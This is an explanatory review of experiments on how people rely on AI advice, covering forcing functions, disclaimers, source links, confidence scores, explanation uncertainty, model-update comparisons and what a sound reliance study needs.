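A design that makes people suspicious of an AI will reduce overreliance, but it may increase underreliance just as much. Suppose people follow 80% of an AI's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. A warning that lowers both figures by 20 points doesn't make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but a warning that lowers only the second figure does. The useful measure is therefore the gap between how often people follow right answers and how often they follow wrong ones. Designers also have to consider how much time and effort any improvement takes, and how much of users' goodwill it loses.

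### Thinking before seeing the advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether cognitive forcing functions would make people examine an AI's advice more carefully. These are devices that interrupt snap judgements, such as the checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" that hospitals use with doctors. The study's 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Its explanation gave the carbohydrate reduction and similarity of flavour for each suggested replacement.

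Some participants saw the advice and explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice. The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Had to answer, wait or click first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
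| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was right (estimate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Buçinca and colleagues do not report the last row, but it can be roughly estimated from the first two, because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions. Forcing people to think raised their accuracy by about 19 points when the AI was wrong and seems to have lowered it by about five when the AI was right. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Even with forcing, people did far worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

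The three forcing designs did not differ significantly. Waiting may work as well as answering first, or the groups may have been too small to show a difference. The group averages only weakly support the trade-off Buçinca and colleagues describe, in which people like the most effective designs least. Trust fell from 3.91 to 3.72 out of 5 and liking from 3.78 to 3.62, but either change could be due to chance. Only perceived complexity changed reliably, rising from 2.64 to 2.95. Individuals who trusted and liked the system less did better when it was wrong, but they may have disliked it because they had noticed its mistakes.

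The benefit may also depend on how much a person enjoys demanding mental work. When the advice was wrong, forcing raised the share of people who found both the right ingredient to remove and its best replacement from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy such work. Among other people the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups improved substantially on the simpler question of which ingredient to remove.

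In most of the reliance experiments described earlier, participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. They may therefore have followed wrong advice less often than people who see the AI's answer together with the question, as most users do.

### Disclaimers, highlighting and hidden answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three ways of changing a language model's advice. They gave 400 people two hard LSAT questions and asked them to estimate the contents of two jars, one holding 403 chickpeas and the other 856 jelly beans. Everyone answered, saw advice and reasoning from GPT-4o, and answered again. One group saw the advice unchanged, and the others saw one of these versions:

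- Disclaimer: a closing sentence reminded people to verify the information and adapt it to their problem.
- Highlighting: words to which the model had given a low probability appeared in pink or red.
- Hidden answer: the text argued for an option without naming it, or stopped before the last step of the calculation.

The researchers set the LSAT advice to be right about half the time. The next table covers cases where someone's first answer differed from the advice.

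| LSAT questions | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged advice | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Hidden answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

Highlighting and hidden answers made people follow less advice, both right and wrong, although the drop for right advice could be due to chance. The one-sentence disclaimer was the only version that seemed to help with both kinds.

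Relying on that result would be premature. Bo and colleagues tested the ratio of right advice followed to wrong advice followed, and the disclaimer's improvement was significant at p = .04. It was the only significant result among twelve comparisons of that ratio across the two tasks. The disclaimer did not reliably improve the ratio for the jars. The ratio is also a questionable target. Someone who follows 10% of right advice and 5% of wrong advice has a ratio of 2, better than any group in the table, but rejects 90% of the right advice.

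None of the changes significantly improved final accuracy. The questions had five options and only 36% of people's first answers were right, so a person who rejected the AI's wrong answer may have kept a wrong answer of their own.

The disclaimer took hardly any extra time to read. Hiding the AI's answer nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice about jars, relative to their first estimate, and many ignored the advice instead of finishing the calculation. Hiding the answer reduced how often people followed bad advice from 85% to 57%, but also how often they followed good advice, from 91% to 67%, if any movement towards the AI's answer counts as following it. People rated all three versions as less helpful than unchanged advice, and the highlighted version as less accurate too.

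People also usually didn't know when they had made a mistake. On the LSAT questions, their confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or ignored the AI than after they made the right choice. Among those who followed the AI, only the disclaimer group gained significantly less confidence when the advice was wrong than when it was correct. But each person saw only four pieces of advice, and people may soon stop reading a warning that appears under every answer.

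### Sources and visible contradictions

Links to sources let people check a claim without relying on the model's reasoning. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 participants eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Participants saw answers from an invented assistant called Theta, which was right half the time. Each answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both.

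The last column of the table projects how accurate people would be if Theta were right 90% of the time and they still followed its right and wrong answers at the same rates.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Accuracy | Projected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
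| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

When Theta's answers came without sources, people followed wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what people already believed. Explanations made people more likely to follow both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to follow right answers and less likely to follow wrong ones.

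The best design depends on how often the AI is right. Sources alone gave the highest accuracy in the experiment. By the same projection, explanations alone would do better than sources alone if the AI were right more than about 75% of the time, because people would have more to gain from accepting right answers than from catching wrong ones. Showing both would be best for any AI that is right more than about 57% of the time. The projection counts all errors equally, which a hospital might not want to do.

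When sources were added to a bare answer, people took about 11 seconds longer if Theta was right and 30 seconds longer if it was wrong, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong and sources were available, people who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway. They still accepted most of the wrong answers, even though the linked pages were relevant and mostly accurate. A system that linked to poor or invented sources could easily do worse, since several participants said that the presence of links alone made an answer more credible.

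Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but gave the figures as 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. People followed wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent and about 73% when there was no explanation. Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions, which occurred in only three of the twelve explanations of wrong answers, and those three questions may have differed in other ways. The researchers suggest that interfaces should highlight contradictions, but they didn't test this.

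Having users question the chatbot further seems less promising. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues had 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT and then try again using prompts such as a request to explain why its answer might be wrong. They submitted the same answer in 44 of 47 attempts. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight.

### Evidence on the same screen

Links may go unused partly because following them interrupts the task. In *Show me the evidence*, 208 people assessed eight claims, for example that a windmill could never generate as much energy as went into building it. They saw a language model's verdict and the model's certainty as a percentage, and could open the two documents behind the verdict without leaving the page. Some also read an explanation of the verdict or of the model's uncertainty. All participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more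 research.

All but three participants opened at least one of the evidence documents, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. That share was 83% among participants who had no explanation, compared with 55% to 57% among those who had one, so explanations seem to have partly replaced reading the evidence.

| Shown with the verdict and evidence | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used |
|---|---|---|
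| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The differences between the rows could be due to chance. The paper concludes that people can judge an AI's output well when they have the evidence, and that explanations then need not cause overreliance. The gap between right and wrong verdicts is wide, but every participant had access to the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap the evidence produced. People could also choose "more research" without doing any, whereas Kim and colleagues' participants had to commit to an answer. That difference may explain why people used wrong verdicts much less here.

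The researchers introduced this choice after early trials in which they asked people whether each claim was true. People concentrated on the documents and paid little attention to the AI. That may be the best strategy for someone who only wants the right answer and has time to read.

### How sure is the AI?

Participants in the fact-checking study relied more on verdicts with high certainty, using 62.6% of them compared with 46.5% of those with low certainty. But the researchers had selected the claims so that the model was wrong equally often at both levels. The confidence score therefore could not help participants in this experiment decide which verdicts to check.

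Good calibration may not solve the problem either, because people need the confidence score most when they disagree with the AI. Suppose an AI reports 86% confidence in each of 100 answers. It is right on 76 of the 80 answers a user agrees with, and on 10 of the 20 the user disagrees with. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated because it is right 86 times out of 100, but when the user disagrees, it is right only half the time.

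*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar difficulty among experienced quiz players. In a tournament, 23 players formed teams and chose AI partners from 16 systems. On some questions, a team agreed on an answer, then saw two AI answers with confidence scores and explanations before deciding. When one question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one AI partner gave the wrong answer, carbon, with 93% confidence, and the other gave the right one, nitrogen, with 87%. When the players and an AI disagreed, the AI's confidence predicted who was right only slightly better than chance.

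The teams still did better than either the players or the AI systems alone. They abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. Gor and colleagues recommend calibrated confidence scores, but every team saw scores, so the tournament doesn't show how people would decide without them. The beer-review experiment has the same limitation. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled showed no significant benefit from displaying confidence.

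### Can people allow for an imperfect explanation?

Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing users an estimate of how faithfully LIME's explanation matches the model. Experiments that have tried this are hard to find. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) seem to have come closest in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, where they told people about a general weakness instead of giving each explanation a score.

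In one study, 418 British participants rated an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Each assessment included a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the pixels that had most affected the prediction. Beforehand, one group learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change both the prediction and the map. The other groups received less information.

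People who received this warning rated individual assessments differently from people who had seen no examples, and the two groups also differed on some but not all measures of calibration. However, the warned group did not differ significantly from a group that had seen one confident and one unconfident prediction without the warning. Because this second comparison isolates the warning, the experiment gives little reason to think the warning helped.

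Ventura and colleagues found that the set of lesions a person saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in the gap between people's trust in individual assessments and the AI's performance, compared with about 3% for the introduction. The researchers take this as a sign that people noticed how well the AI was doing. But part of the result may come from how the gap is calculated. Someone who always reports 70% trust is perfectly calibrated for a set on which the AI is 70% accurate and 20 points out for one on which it is 50% accurate, even if they never noticed how well it was doing. The set accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves. Participants made no decisions based on the advice, so the effect on reliance is unknown.

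A different approach is to change the explanation when the inputs are unreliable. *Show or Suppress?* (2021) uses the example of an AI that scores wine from chemical measurements, some of which are imprecise. One version of the explanation shows a range for each feature's score. Another reduces the scores of imprecisely measured features by adding a penalty when LIME fits its linear model *g* to the original model *f*:

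Σ πₓ(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + λ Σ (σᵢ*w*ᵢ)²

Here *w*ᵢ is the weight of feature *i* in the explanation and σᵢ is the uncertainty of its measurement. A higher λ moves more of the explanation from uncertain features to the others. For one wine, the adjustment changed alcohol's score from −6.1 to −0.1.

In interviews, people generally trusted the system more and felt more confident with the adjusted scores. This is a concern for designers because, if the penalty applies only to the explanation, it makes the explanation steadier without changing the model. The wine model still depends on alcohol as much as before, and a measurement error can still change its prediction. Showing the uncertainty ranges had mixed effects. One participant believed that a feature called "vinegar taint" should have raised a wine's score, although the AI gave it −0.1. When she saw that this figure could be off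 by 1.0, she took the uncertainty as a reason to keep her belief and added a point to her own estimate.

### Showing old and new versions side by side

The best evidence on model updates comes from the board-game experiment by Solomon and colleagues. Showing people a board chosen to highlight the differences between two versions of a model helped them reject updates that were no better overall (72.7% correct, against 42.0% for people who saw the board they had just corrected). It also helped them recognise good updates, but only slightly.

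People who saw the corrected board did better on the narrower question of which version played better on that board. When the update was an improvement, they chose correctly 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for the other group. They also felt they could see more clearly how their feedback had changed the program. Overall satisfaction was nearly the same, at 4.98 and 4.90, so a designer who asked only about satisfaction would have had no reason to prefer the more useful comparison.

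At the end, participants chose whether they or the program should play for a bonus. The group that saw the most different boards let the program play more often than the group that saw random boards (p = .02). Its increase over the other two groups was only marginal (p = .068 and .078), even with one-sided tests, which make significance easier to reach. Within this group, people who let the program play had better programs than those who played themselves. The researchers did not find this pattern in the other groups.

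Choosing the right case to show requires knowing which version did better in it. In the game this was easy, because a blue ball added four points and lava subtracted three. A bank could do it only for past applicants whose repayment record it knows. The case where the versions differ most can also be unrepresentative. Suppose a new version is one point better on 17 boards and ten points worse on the eighteenth. It is better on average, but a user who saw only the eighteenth board would reject it. Showing several cases might reduce this risk but would take more time.

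Developers could instead state what has changed. In support of being open about changes, Solomon and colleagues cite *Delta-Audit* (2025), by Hemmat and Fatemi, which according to its subtitle explains "what changes when models change". They mention no evidence that it helps people judge an update. A developer could also describe the new behaviour in a sentence, such as "this version makes more mistakes on elderly patients". Solomon and colleagues told their control group in writing only that the program had been updated. None of the update experiments described so far tested a description of how a model's behaviour had changed.

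### What a sound test needs

A study that tests an explanation has to include some wrong advice from the AI. If the AI is always right, people who accept all its advice get a perfect score, so any design that raises trust looks like an improvement. The wine study kept the AI's performance good throughout, so its interviews can show that people trusted adjusted explanations more, but not whether the added trust was justified. Researchers also need to report results for right and wrong advice separately, as the experiment with meals shows.

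The test also needs a group that sees the same advice without an explanation, and a group with no AI can't replace it. It must record decisions as well as ratings, because the two often differ. Papenmeier and colleagues found such a difference in their experiment with tweets. They suggest that people answer a questionnaire attentively but may follow advice without much thought.

| Experiment | Wrong advice | Same advice without an explanation | Decisions recorded |
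|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bo and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kim and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Show me the evidence* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ventura and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| *Show or Suppress?* | No | No | Yes |

A study can get a "no" and still suit its purpose. Bo and colleagues wanted to compare ways of presenting advice, so unchanged advice with its reasoning was the right baseline. Their "no" means only that the experiment can't show whether explanations themselves help.

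Studies also need enough wrong advice to measure overreliance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in overreliance from 50% to 40%, researchers need about 390 judgements of wrong advice in each group. If the AI is right 90% of the time and each person judges 20 cases, each person sees only two wrong answers, so each group needs about 195 people. If the AI is wrong half the time, each group needs only 39. In practice, studies need more people than this, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other.

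This is why many experiments use an AI that is wrong far more often than anyone would accept in a real product. Researchers can partly correct for this by reweighting the results to a realistic error rate, as in the projection for Theta. But reweighting assumes that people treat each answer the same way however often the AI fails, and people who see frequent mistakes may become more careful. Researchers can test this assumption by giving a smaller group an AI with the realistic error rate and checking whether they follow correct advice about as often as the main group.

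A test of an update also needs cases that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong, because an explanation that helps people catch familiar mistakes may not help them catch new ones.
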